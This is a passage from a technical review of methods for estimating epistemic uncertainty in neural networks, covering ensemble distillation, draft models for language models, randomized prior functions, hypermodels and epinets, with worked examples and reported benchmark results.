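where i runs over the training inputs, j runs over the members, and Dir is the density that the student's distribution gives to a member's prediction. With two classes, the Dirichlet is the Beta distribution. For the drawing in an unfamiliar style, where the members gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when both parameters are about 0.91. This distribution is nearly flat, with a variance of 0.088 where the members had 0.107. For the ambiguous drawing, the loss keeps falling as the distribution narrows to a spike at 0.5. Some patterns don't fit at all: if half the members say 0.2 and half say 0.8, no Beta distribution has peaks at both values.

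A more serious limitation is that the sum runs only over training inputs. The student isn't trained to match the members on unfamiliar inputs, so its output there is an extrapolation. The members may also agree closely on examples they all trained on, which leaves little disagreement for the student to learn.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues address the second problem with Bootstrap-Distill in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They train 100 networks, each on a random 80 percent of the data, and distil them into one student. Each example is left out of training for about 20 of the networks, so disagreement among the 100 on that example partly reflects how well networks predict inputs they haven't seen.

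Shen and colleagues compared the Bootstrap-Distill student with other single networks that output a Dirichlet distribution. Most of these were *evidential* networks, which learn the distribution directly from ordinary labels. The comparison used mutual information to detect four kinds of unfamiliar image. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged over the four was 0.949 for Bootstrap-Distill, 0.943 for the best evidential network and 0.933 for EnD². Bootstrap-Distill's lead was small, and the same evidential network did better on average area under the precision–recall curve, scoring 0.932 to Bootstrap-Distill's 0.920.

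Distillation has a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where EnD² averaged an AUROC of 0.757 and no evidential network exceeded 0.706. Shen and colleagues report that Bootstrap-Distill also did well. Performance depends on the source of the variation the student learns from, as a student distilled from one network with randomly disabled units scored only 0.316 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, well below chance.

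Results for detecting the student's own mistakes were mixed. On CIFAR-100, with the highest class probability as the score, Bootstrap-Distill had an AUROC of 0.857 and one evidential network had 0.861. These AUROCs are hard to compare because the two networks made different mistakes. Bootstrap-Distill classified 65.4 percent of the images correctly, and the evidential network only 55.9 percent.

The strongest result in favour of Bootstrap-Distill is that its epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew, while that of the evidential networks stayed almost constant. The student takes only as much compute to run as one network, but training it requires 100 extra training runs, equivalent to about 80 runs on the full dataset. Using fewer networks reduced the training compute but made detection worse, especially on CIFAR-100. The comparison also leaves out the 100-network ensemble,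 so it doesn't measure how much distillation loses.

### Small draft models for a large language model

Training even five large language models is rarely affordable. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use small models in their place. Some systems already run a small *draft model* that proposes the next few tokens (words or parts of words) for the large *target model* to check. With K drafts that give predictions q₁, …, q_K and have the average q̄, the estimate for a token is

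(1/K) Σ KL(qₖ ‖ p) = (1/K) Σ KL(qₖ ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

where p stands for the target's prediction averaged over its plausible weight settings. The first term on the right is the mutual information among the drafts, and the second is the gap between their average and the target. The identity is exact, but reading the total as the target's epistemic uncertainty requires the drafts to vary as plausible versions of the target would. Suppose every draft gives a token probability 0.5 because it is too small to do better, while all plausible versions of the target give it 0.9. The estimate is then 0.74 bits, although the target's epistemic uncertainty is 0.

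Park and colleagues trained six draft models with 3 billion parameters each on different portions of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems. To approximate p with less computation, they trained one more model to match the average prediction of randomly perturbed copies of the target. The root-mean-square error of the estimate was 0.204, compared with 0.327 for untrained drafts and 0.317 for drafts that differed only in random noise added to their starting weights. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the error was 0.444, compared with 0.572 without training.

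The experimenters measured these errors against a reference built from three copies of the target, each with random noise added to its weights. Disagreement among the copies measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in its weights. It may differ from the disagreement among models trained separately on the same data, which the experimenters did not measure.

The practical gain was smaller when Park and colleagues used the estimates to detect wrong answers. Trained drafts had an AUROC of 0.784 and untrained drafts 0.785, while perturbing the large model itself three times gave 0.782. Training did improve calibration, making the estimated probabilities of error more accurate. Running six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one pass of the 8-billion-parameter model took slightly more computation than three passes of the large model. The 1-billion-parameter drafts reduced computation by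 42 percent, with an AUROC of 0.778.

A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among its networks, which arises because they start from different random weights and process the training data in different orders. Bootstrapping adds to this disagreement by omitting different examples from each network's training set. Distillation adds no information about uncertainty. The student network learns to reproduce its teachers' disagreement on the training inputs, and its estimates for unfamiliar inputs depend on how it generalizes.

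## Randomized prior functions and hypermodels

Random starting weights and resampled data leave it partly to chance whether the members of an ensemble disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with eleven points evenly spaced from x = −1 to x = 1, where the target is 0 at every point except the last. Small networks with different starting weights fit the points and agree almost perfectly everywhere else, even far outside the interval. Bootstrapping makes the members disagree to the right of the data, because some of them are trained without the last point. On the left, the targets are 0 in every resample, so the members agree even far from the data.

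Their remedy is to build disagreement into the ensemble. Member k outputs the sum

fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

where fₖ is an ordinary trainable network and pₖ is a *prior function*, a network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only fₖ until the sum fits the data. If pₖ outputs 0.8 at a training input whose target is 0, fₖ learns to output −0.8 there, so the members agree near the data. Far from the data, training does not force fₖ to cancel pₖ, and the differences among the prior functions remain. (Random network distillation also uses a fixed random network, but as a target for another network to imitate.)

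### An exact result for linear models

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this method can produce exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose that yᵢ = θᵀxᵢ plus noise of variance σ², and that the prior gives each weight in θ a mean of 0 and a variance of λ. To produce one sample, draw weights θ̃ from the prior and add fresh noise of variance σ² to each target, which gives ỹᵢ. Then find the correction δ that minimizes

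Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − (θ̃ + δ)ᵀxᵢ)² + (σ²/λ)‖δ‖²

and output θ̂ = θ̃ + δ. Here θ̃ plays the part of the prior function and δ that of the trainable network.

To prove that θ̂ is a posterior sample, stack the inputs into a matrix X and write A = XᵀX/σ² + I/λ, where I is the identity matrix. Setting the gradient to zero gives

A θ̂ = Xᵀỹ/σ² + θ̃/λ

The right-hand side is Gaussian with mean Xᵀy/σ², so θ̂ is Gaussian with mean A⁻¹Xᵀy/σ², the posterior mean. The noise on the targets contributes XᵀX/σ² to the covariance of the right-hand side, and the prior draw contributes I/λ. These sum to A, so the covariance of θ̂ is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, the posterior covariance. Since a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance, θ̂ follows the posterior distribution.

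Take a single weight, prior and noise variances of 1, and three observations at x = 1. The solution is then

θ̂ = (θ̃ + ỹ₁ + ỹ₂ + ỹ₃)/4

Each of the four terms in the bracket has variance 1, so θ̂ has variance 4/16 = 1/4. The Bayesian posterior variance is also 1/4, because the prior and the three observations each add 1 to the precision, and the variance is 1 divided by the total. Leaving out either kind of randomness makes the variance too small.

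| What varies between members | Variance of the solution |
|---|---|
| Prior draw and target noise | 1/4 |
| Target noise only | 3/16 |
| Prior draw only | 1/16 |
| Neither | 0 |

With n observations, the prior draw contributes 1/(n + 1)² to the variance and the target noise contributes n/(n + 1)². The prior draw therefore supplies all of the variance when there are no data and almost none when there are many observations.

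### Which steps fail in deep networks

The proof depends on θ̂ being a linear function of the noise and the prior draw, which is false for the weights of a deep network. It also assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training reaches it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training may not reach any of them.

The penalty on δ is another weak point. Without it, δ could cancel the prior draw completely in the one-weight example, leaving a variance of 1/3, all from target noise. Osband and colleagues' algorithm for deep networks has no explicit penalty. It relies on gradient descent to change fₖ no more than the data require, and no theorem guarantees that the right amount of prior variation survives. When a network has learned to cancel pₖ at the training inputs, its output elsewhere may also cancel pₖ or may add to it. Osband and colleagues present the linear result as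 a sanity check that several popular methods fail, and base their case for deep networks on experiments.

### Exploring without rewards

The experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each ensemble member estimates the future reward of every action. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random, then takes the actions with the highest estimates from that member until the episode ends. Each experience has a 50 percent chance of entering a given member's training data, a form of bootstrapping.

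One task is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right at every step reaches the reward of 1. An agent that explores randomly needs on the order of 2^N episodes to learn to reach it. Osband and colleagues ran ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows, for up to 500,000 episodes. Only bootstrapped ensembles with prior functions scaled to large grids, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without prior functions did worse, as did an agent with a bonus for rarely visited states, even though it had exact visit counts.

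On this task, members without prior functions learn from early episodes that moving right brings a small penalty and no reward. A prior function makes some members overestimate the value of squares the agent has never reached. When the agent samples one of these members, it acts on that member's estimates for the whole episode, despite the small penalties along the way.

Osband and colleagues also tried pulling each member's weights towards its random starting weights. In a linear model this is equivalent to adding a prior function, but in the grid experiments it helped little or not at all at any strength. They suggest this is because a penalty on the many weights of a large network barely constrains its output. The starting weights also affect how well the network trains, so they are a poor place to encode a prior.

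In another task, the agent must swing up a hanging pole by moving a cart. It is penalised for moving the cart and rewarded only when the pole is upright, balanced and centred. The ensemble with prior functions learned to do this, and no other method earned a positive reward. Prior functions also changed the agent's behaviour on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with hundreds of steps between rewards, though that result is an average of only three runs.

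These experiments are good evidence that prior functions maintain disagreement between ensemble members where there is no data. They are weaker evidence that the amount of disagreement is right, because exploration can succeed as long as some member estimates a high enough value for what hasn't been explored.

### Prior functions with and without bootstrapping

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen et al., 2022) tested the two ingredients separately. Adding a second, independent weight to the one-weight example shows why prior functions alone may not be enough. The second weight has 99 observations and a posterior variance of 1/100. Without target noise, an ensemble has a variance of 1/16 for the first weight and 1/10,000 for the second. Multiplying the variance of the prior draws by 4 corrects the first variance but leaves the second 25 times too small. Multiplying by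 100 corrects the second but makes the first 25 times too large.

Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Let γᵢ be the average ratio of signal to noise along direction i, γ̄ the mean of these ratios, and T the number of examples. If an ensemble has prior draws but no target noise, and its mean is correct, then the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior to the ensemble's distribution is at least

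½ Σᵢ ln((1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ))

When the ratios are equal, the bound is 0 and a well-chosen prior scale can make up for the missing noise. The bound grows as the ratios diverge.

Experiments on neural networks partly follow this pattern. In Osband and colleagues' Neural Testbed, prior functions improved an ensemble's joint score from 1.356 to 1.015, with the largest gain when there were few training examples. Dwaracherla and colleagues extended the testbed to 100-dimensional inputs and found that bootstrapping added nothing to prior functions if they tuned the settings for each problem. Bootstrapping helped when they used the same settings for every problem, and when they made the noise uneven by changing a quarter of the training labels in one class.

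The prior functions in these tests had the same design as the networks that generated the problems, an advantage that real data do not offer. On CIFAR-10 photographs, prior functions still clearly improved joint predictions, especially with small training sets. But when Dwaracherla and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, an ensemble with prior functions did about as well as a plain one. They suspect that small random image networks make ineffective prior functions in that setting. Bootstrapping that kept 75 or 90 percent of the examples did give a clear improvement.

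The number of members also matters. Without corrupted labels, bootstrapping with only half of the examples made ensembles of ten worse on CIFAR-10, while prior functions helped more with 100 members than with ten. Prior functions improve the distribution that each member comes from, but drawing enough members still takes computation.

### Hypermodels

A *hypermodel* is a function g with parameters ν that maps a random index z to all the weights of a base network. Once trained, it can generate any number of networks, so there is no need to train ensemble members separately. An ensemble is a special case in which z selects from a fixed list of weight settings.

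Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, train ν to minimize

E_z[ (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ + σaᵢᵀz − f(xᵢ; g_ν(z)))² + (1/2λ)‖g_ν(z) − g_ν₀(z)‖² ]

where E_z is an average over Gaussian draws of z, f(x; θ) is the base network with weights θ, and ν₀ stands for the starting parameters. Each example i has its own fixed random vector aᵢ of length 1. The term σaᵢᵀz is therefore Gaussian noise of variance σ², and it is the same every time the same z comes up. For any one z, this is the linear-Gaussian recipe again, with noisy targets and a pull towards a prior draw g_ν₀(z). Each training step uses a batch of examples and a few random values of z.

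The simplest choice is a *linear hypermodel*, g(z) = μ + Bz. If the base network has N weights and the index z has m numbers, μ has N entries and B has N × m, for a total of N(m + 1) parameters. With a million weights and an index of 30 numbers, that is 31 million parameters, as many as in an ensemble of 31 networks. Letting the weights follow a general Gaussian would require m = N, or about a trillion parameters. In practice, designers restrict B, for instance by giving each layer its own part of the index.

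A short index can make the hypermodel's variance inaccurate. In the one-weight example, if the prior draw is also a random unit vector times z, the best linear hypermodel has a variance of 1/4 only on average over the random vectors. With few index dimensions, these vectors overlap by chance, and the noise on different examples becomes correlated. With ten dimensions, the variance has a standard deviation of about 0.1 around 1/4. This fits an experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues in which longer indices led to better decisions, with little gain beyond a certain length.

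They evaluated hypermodels on *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent used *Thompson sampling*: it draws one z and takes the action for which the resulting network predicts the highest reward. When there were many actions with unrelated rewards, a linear hypermodel needed 50 to 100 times less computation than an ensemble to reach the target performance. This case favours the hypermodel, because the exact posterior is an independent Gaussian for each action and the hypermodel had the same form.

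In a harder problem, a small neural network generated the rewards, so the agent could use what it learned about one action to predict the rewards of others. With 200 actions, ensembles did about as well as a linear hypermodel with an index of 30 numbers. With more actions the hypermodel did better, and enlarging the ensemble from 10 to 300 networks did not close the gap, so too few samples was probably not the ensemble's only problem. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that the networks in the ensemble sometimes fit their data unreliably, so the hypermodel's advantage may come more from easier training than from a better posterior. Both methods also did better here without target noise, although the linear theory requires it. The randomness of gradient descent may already have supplied enough noise, but adding target noise did help when the rewards were noisier.

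Because hypermodel samples take little compute, they also allow strategies that an ensemble of ordinary size cannot support. In one problem, exactly one of 200 components was nonzero, and an agent could test them singly or in groups. Thompson sampling tests only actions that might be optimal, so it eliminated one component at a time. An agent that estimated the value of information from 500 hypermodel samples chose group tests that halved the candidates each time, and it did much better.

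Dwaracherla and colleagues also prove that linear hypermodels can approximate essentially any distribution over functions on a finite set of inputs. In the proof, the hypermodel passes z directly into the base network as some of its weights, and the base network transforms z and the input into the required output. More complex hypermodels therefore can't represent more distributions in principle, though they might train better. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the posterior.

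On the Neural Testbed, a hypermodel scored 1.107 for joint predictions, much better than a plain ensemble but not as good as an ensemble with prior functions. Hypermodels are hard to scale to large networks, mainly because they must generate every weight. Measuring disagreement also requires running the whole base network once for each of several values of z. The *epinet* of Osband and colleagues avoids both problems by adding a small network that depends on z to an ordinary one that does not.

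### Choosing the scale of the prior

Designers usually multiply the prior function by a number that sets how far the ensemble members differ before training. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) describes this multiplier as controlling the prior belief about uncertainty. *Hypermodels for Exploration* includes a prior function for the same reason ensembles do. Without one, an ordinary network would need large starting weights to begin with a wide range of predictions, and training would become very slow.

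The rabbit-or-duck classifier shows what this number means. Suppose that training has not changed the difference between a member's two class scores for an unfamiliar drawing, and that this difference is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average probability of "rabbit" is 0.5 for every s, but the spread of that probability across members depends strongly on s.

| s | Probability of "rabbit", one standard deviation either side of the mean score | Variance of the probability |
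|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.00005 to 0.99995 | 0.21 |

The total variance of the label is 0.25 in each row. The ensemble treats the unfamiliar drawing almost like a fair coin when s = 0.1, and almost like a coin with the same unknown face on both sides when s = 10. Training data from other kinds of drawing may not show which treatment is right.

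A prior scale that is too small harms exploration more than one that is too large. On the cart task of Osband and colleagues, agents with small scales soon settled on keeping the cart still and earned nothing, while those with large scales took longer to learn. Dwaracherla and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they gave a hypermodel the wrong prior variance. A very small variance led to huge losses, while a large one led to moderate losses from unnecessary exploration.

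Dwaracherla and colleagues found that predictive performance on the Neural Testbed was not very sensitive to the prior scale, as long as it was roughly right. But the right scale can depend on the size of the dataset. Without target noise, the variance of the prior draws in the one-weight example should be (1 + n) times the true prior variance, so a scale tuned on a small dataset would be too small for a large one.

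In these studies, the experimenters mostly chose the scale by trying several values and keeping the best. That works if the test problems include the kind of unfamiliar input that will matter later. Otherwise, the tuning only shows how fast disagreement should shrink near the data. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) suggests that a well-chosen architecture or pretraining can make the prior more meaningful. Osband and colleagues left open which prior functions are appropriate and whether a system could learn them.

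In randomized prior functions and hypermodels, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from a prior that the designer chooses. The data determine where the prior's variation shrinks, and target noise or bootstrapping helps determine how quickly. Far from the data, the measured uncertainty largely reflects the designer's assumption about how much the answer could vary.

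## Epinets

An *epinet* is a small network added to an ordinary one to represent epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues introduced it in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. The base network runs only once per input because, unlike in a hypermodel, it does not depend on the random index z. Only the epinet runs again for each z.

### The architecture

The output is a sum of three terms:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z)

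The base network μ is an ordinary classifier that gives one score per class. The features φ(x) are values from inside it, usually from its last hidden layer, and sometimes include the raw input. The index z is a list of D independent Gaussian numbers. The epinet consists of a learnable part σᴸ, whose outputs start close to zero, and a prior function σᴾ, a random network with fixed weights. Softmax turns the sum of the base network and epinet outputs into class probabilities, and the variation of these probabilities with z represents epistemic uncertainty.

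For C classes, the learnable part is a small network that takes φ(x) and z as input and outputs D × C numbers. Each class score is a sum of D of these numbers, weighted by the entries of z. Because z is also an input to the network, the scores can be nonlinear in z.

When the training algorithm computes the epinet's gradient, it treats φ(x) as a constant, so training the epinet doesn't change the features it takes as input. Osband and colleagues found that this "stop gradient" made good performance on new data more reliable. Researchers can also freeze a finished network and train only the epinet.

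### One training step and one joint prediction

A training step takes a batch of labelled examples and draws a few values of z. For each example and each z, it computes the log loss of the prediction from f(x, z). It averages these losses, adds a penalty on large weights and adjusts the trainable weights to reduce the total.

Suppose, for simplicity, that z is a single number equal to 1 or −1, and that the label of a drawing is "rabbit". The base network scores "rabbit" 0.4 above "duck", the prior function adds 0.8z to this gap, and the learnable part adds bz, with b still at 0. The gap is then 1.2 for z = 1 and −0.4 for z = −1, so the probability of "rabbit" is 0.77 and 0.40, respectively.

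Widening the gap lowers the log loss at a rate of one minus the probability, which is 0.23 for one value of z and 0.60 for the other. The base network's output contributes equally to both gaps, so a gradient step of size 1 raises it by the average of the two rates, 0.42. The same step changes b by the average of 0.23 and −0.60, which is −0.18. The gaps are now 1.43 and 0.20, and the difference between them has shrunk from 1.6 to 1.23 because the learnable part has begun to cancel the prior function for this drawing.

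For a joint prediction of τ labels, draw many values of z and average the products of the class probabilities:

P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_z[ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z) ]

Each product must use the same z for every label. Suppose that for an unfamiliar drawing the base network's gap is 0 and the epinet adds 2.2z, where z is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The probability of "rabbit" is then 0.9 or 0.1. The chance that two people both answer "rabbit" is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41, and the chance that the first says "rabbit" and the second "duck" is 0.09. Drawing a new z for each label would give every pair a probability of 0.25 and lose the information about epistemic uncertainty.

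### Epistemic neural networks as a class

Osband and colleagues call any network with a random extra input of this kind an *epistemic neural network*. A plain ensemble qualifies if z is a random integer that picks a member, and so does an ordinary network that ignores z. Because the definition specifies only an interface and doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates, they judge such networks by joint log loss.

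A *Bayesian neural network* is a base network with a probability distribution over its weights. Their Theorem 3 states that every Bayesian neural network can be written as an epistemic one with the same base network, but the reverse is false. The first claim holds because a suitable function can turn Gaussian numbers into a sample from any distribution over weights. The epistemic network applies this function to z and runs the base network with the resulting weights.

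Some epistemic networks cannot be reproduced by any distribution over the base network's weights. For example, suppose the base network computes θx, a straight line through the origin, and the epistemic network computes θx + θ′z, where the random variable z shifts the line up or down. At x = 0, the epistemic network's output varies with z, but the base network outputs 0 whatever the value of θ.

This result depends on holding the base network fixed. If the base network also had an intercept, a distribution over that intercept would produce the same random shift. More generally, one can treat z as random weights in a larger network that includes the epinet. Theorem 3 therefore shows that an epinet can express uncertainty that the base network's own weights cannot, but it does not show that the epinet lies outside the Bayesian approach.

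### Why ordinary log loss can be enough

An epinet's training loss scores one label at a time, and marginal log loss does not reward a network for representing the spread of plausible hypotheses. The epinet can still produce useful joint predictions because its prior function differs for each value of the index z, so each value acts like one member of an ensemble with prior functions.

But varying the scores around a given average never lowers the loss. Log loss is a convex function of the scores, so the average loss over z is at least as high as the loss at the average score. In the example with gaps of 2.2 and −2.2, the average loss is 1.2 nats whichever label is correct, and removing the variation would lower it to 0.69. Variation remains after training only because the loss did not push the learnable part to cancel the prior function at that input, or because the weight penalty, the network's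 size or the end of training prevented the cancellation.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a similar loss. Without a prior or other regularization, the best solution may be a point estimate with no variation.

Theorem 4 of *Epistemic Neural Networks* gives a case where the remaining variation is exactly right. The model is linear, with a prior variance of σ₀² for each weight and a noise variance of σ²:

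f(x, z) = ζᵀx + zᵀηx + σ₀zᵀP₀x

Here ζ and η are trainable, and the columns of P₀ are fixed random vectors of length 1. The loss for example i is

(f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − σcᵢᵀz)²

averaged over z, plus a penalty on ζ and η of strength σ²/(Nσ₀²) per example, where N is the number of examples. As with hypermodels, cᵢ is a fixed random vector of length 1 that supplies the target noise. The theorem states that as the number of index dimensions grows, the distribution of the trained function over z converges to the exact Bayesian posterior. (The printed proof drops a factor of σ₀ at one point, but the result is correct.)

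The mean is correct for any index length, but the variance is accurate only when the index is long, because short random vectors overlap by chance, as they do in a linear hypermodel. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the variance is typically off by about 22 percent with 30 index dimensions and about 4 percent with 1,000.

A linear epinet with D index dimensions can also show uncertainty along at most D independent directions of the input. If the input has 100 numbers and the index has eight, the epinet shows no uncertainty in at least 92 independent directions, however little data there is. The nonlinear epinets used in practice don't have this strict limit, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

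Osband and colleagues, who call the theorem a sanity check, also used a different loss in their experiments. They trained their classifiers with plain log loss, without the noise terms cᵢ that the theorem requires to keep the variance from being too small. They do describe a version for classification that omits a random subset of the examples for each z, and recommend it when label noise is high and uneven.

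### The Neural Testbed and ImageNet

On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues used an epinet with an eight-dimensional index, z. Its learnable part had two hidden layers of 15 units, and its prior function was a sum of eight small random networks, each weighted by one entry of z. Together, these add about 1,900 parameters to the base network's 2,800 when inputs are two-dimensional. All the tuned methods scored about the same at predicting single labels. On joint predictions, the epinet did much better than an ensemble of 100 networks, even though the full model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member.

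They roughly adjusted the prior scale and the weight penalty for each kind of problem, based on the number of training examples and the amount of label noise. Joint predictions got worse when the prior scale was too small or too large, but single-label predictions improved as the scale shrank. Tuning an epinet on ordinary validation loss would therefore tend to lead to too small a scale and too little epistemic uncertainty.

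The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The base networks were trained ResNet image classifiers with 50 to 200 layers and frozen weights. The epinet had an index dimension of 30, and its learnable part had one hidden layer of 50 units. It trained for nine passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base networks. Its prior function combined a random copy of the learnable part, which takes the features as input, with 30 small random convolutional networks, which take the image's pixels.

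For comparison, Osband and colleagues trained 100 networks of the smallest size, ResNet-50, and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Adding the epinet left classification error and marginal log loss almost unchanged. But it achieved a far lower joint log loss than the 100-network ensemble, although the whole model had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. Each joint prediction averaged over 1,000 values of z, and these 1,000 epinet runs took less than half of the total computation. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar.

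The size of the ImageNet gain is hard to interpret, because dyadic sampling with one label per photograph can't penalize a predictor for treating ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a batch contains ten labels from two photographs, and two predictors both give each photograph's correct label a probability of 0.5. One treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats. The other treats all its uncertainty as epistemic, so its joint loss is 2 × 0.69 = 1.4 nats, which is much lower even if the photographs are ambiguous.

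Two further results suggest that this matters. Sharpening the epinet's predictions after training, by dividing the logits by a temperature below 1, improved its joint score more than its other scores. The strongest of four other single-network methods came close to the 100-network ensemble, and Collier and colleagues designed that method to model noisy labels, a form of aleatoric uncertainty. Osband and colleagues note that it can be written as a kind of epinet. The Testbed is better evidence that an epinet separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because its experimenters can draw a new label for every copy.

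### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Lu and colleagues tested the same ImageNet epinets on altered and unfamiliar images without retraining them. In one test, they applied 16 types of corruption to ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. The epinet made about as many errors as its base network and was slightly better calibrated. Its joint log loss was again much lower than the ensembles'.

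The models' predictions showed some uncertainty on the photographs chosen to fool ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Average confidence in the predicted class was between 34 and 42 percent, and fewer than 5 percent of the photographs led to a wrong answer with more than 95 percent confidence. The comparison with ensembles is somewhat unfair here because every ensemble member was a ResNet-50.

The models failed more seriously on photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes. The ordinary networks and the ensembles were more confident about these than about familiar photographs, and the epinet did only slightly better. The temperature had been tuned on familiar data and had improved the epinet's scores on ImageNet, but it generally did not help on the new images, where epistemic uncertainty matters most, and in a few cases it did significant harm. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets "are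 far from the complete solution."

### Choosing questions for human raters

Language models were an early application. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) adds an epinet to the language model BERT and trains it on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Later work concentrates on *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the best agent used an epistemic neural network to choose which pairs of responses to show raters, and it reached high performance with far fewer questions.

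Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the idea to a model with nine billion parameters. They attached 100 small networks to the last layer of their reward model, each paired with its own fixed prior function. The index z is a whole number from 1 to 100 that picks one pair, rather than a Gaussian index as in an epinet, so the design is an ensemble with prior functions on shared features. The additions increased the parameter count by well under 5 percent.

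For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses. The algorithm uses each of the 100 networks to compute the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, then asks a rater to compare the pair for which this probability varies most across the networks. That variance is the epistemic term of the variance formula. Two responses that say the same thing in different words are a poor choice, because the rater's preference is close to random and all the networks can predict a probability near one half.

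In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs using the reward model's initial parameters, before training it on any preferences, so the variance came entirely from random networks applied to the features of a pretrained language model. Responses with similar meanings presumably have similar features, so the random networks give them similar scores. This is encouraging evidence that pretraining can make a random prior meaningful.

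The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match a standard method that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues use fitted curves to project a thousandfold saving at a million answers, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. The answers came from a simulated rater, a larger reward model trained on real human preferences.

Uncertainty modelling accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collects all its answers before it updates the language model, while the new algorithm updates after every batch and adds a small constant to the training signal to prevent performance from collapsing. A version with these two changes but no uncertainty modelling also did much better than the standard method. Asghari and colleagues plot both versions and describe the further gain from uncertainty-guided questions as large, but don't quantify its share of the saving.

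### Tests by other groups

Overlapping teams that include the inventors of the epinet ran the Testbed, ImageNet, distribution-shift and reward-model experiments. Chenreddy and Delage, at HEC Montréal, independently tested epinets in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions. The agent's value estimates are unreliable for actions that are rare in the record, and always choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. A common remedy is to train an ensemble and use its lowest estimate for each action.

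Chenreddy and Delage instead form an ellipsoid of plausible values for all the actions together and use the point in it that is worst for the agent's current policy. They can build the ellipsoid from an ensemble or an epinet. Their epinet is linear in z, so its values are Gaussian and a formula gives the ellipsoid without sampling. The table shows average scores on two simulated control tasks, where 100 is the score of a reference policy.

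| Task and recorded steps | Lowest ensemble estimate | Ellipsoid from ensemble | Ellipsoid from epinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole, 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ellipsoid, since the ensemble improves with it too. The epinet's contribution is to match the ensemble with significantly less computation. It ranked among the top three methods on each of five Atari games. These results support the claim that epinets need less computation, but they do not replicate the finding that an epinet outperforms very large ensembles.

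*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) reports a more mixed result. A *GFlowNet* is a network that builds objects step by step and learns to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. On an 8 × 8 grid with four separate regions of high reward, adding an epinet brought the learned distribution much closer to the correct one. On a 16 × 16 grid with a budget of 32,000 attempts, the standard epinet did about as poorly as no epinet. A modified version found all four regions, and it differed only in its prior function, which picked one of its random networks at a time instead of taking a weighted sum of all of them.

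Other researchers have adopted the method without testing its central claim. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) uses an epinet in a recommender system to estimate interest in new content, and cites the comparison with large ensembles as established. Epinets are missing from two broad comparisons, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025), which covers eight methods, including ensembles and evidential networks, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which covers a similar range on ten image datasets. Independently repeating the ImageNet experiment with several human labels per image would be more informative than another application.

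### What frozen features cannot separate

Suppose a base network has learned to tell rabbits from ducks, and a photograph of a cat produces exactly the same features as a photograph of a rabbit. If the epinet reads only these features, f(x, z) is the same for both photographs at every z, so the epinet will be as certain about the cat as it is about the rabbit. Neither a longer index nor a better prior scale can change this. Ordinary classifier training does little to prevent such overlap, because features that distinguish cats from rabbits don't help the network tell rabbits from ducks.

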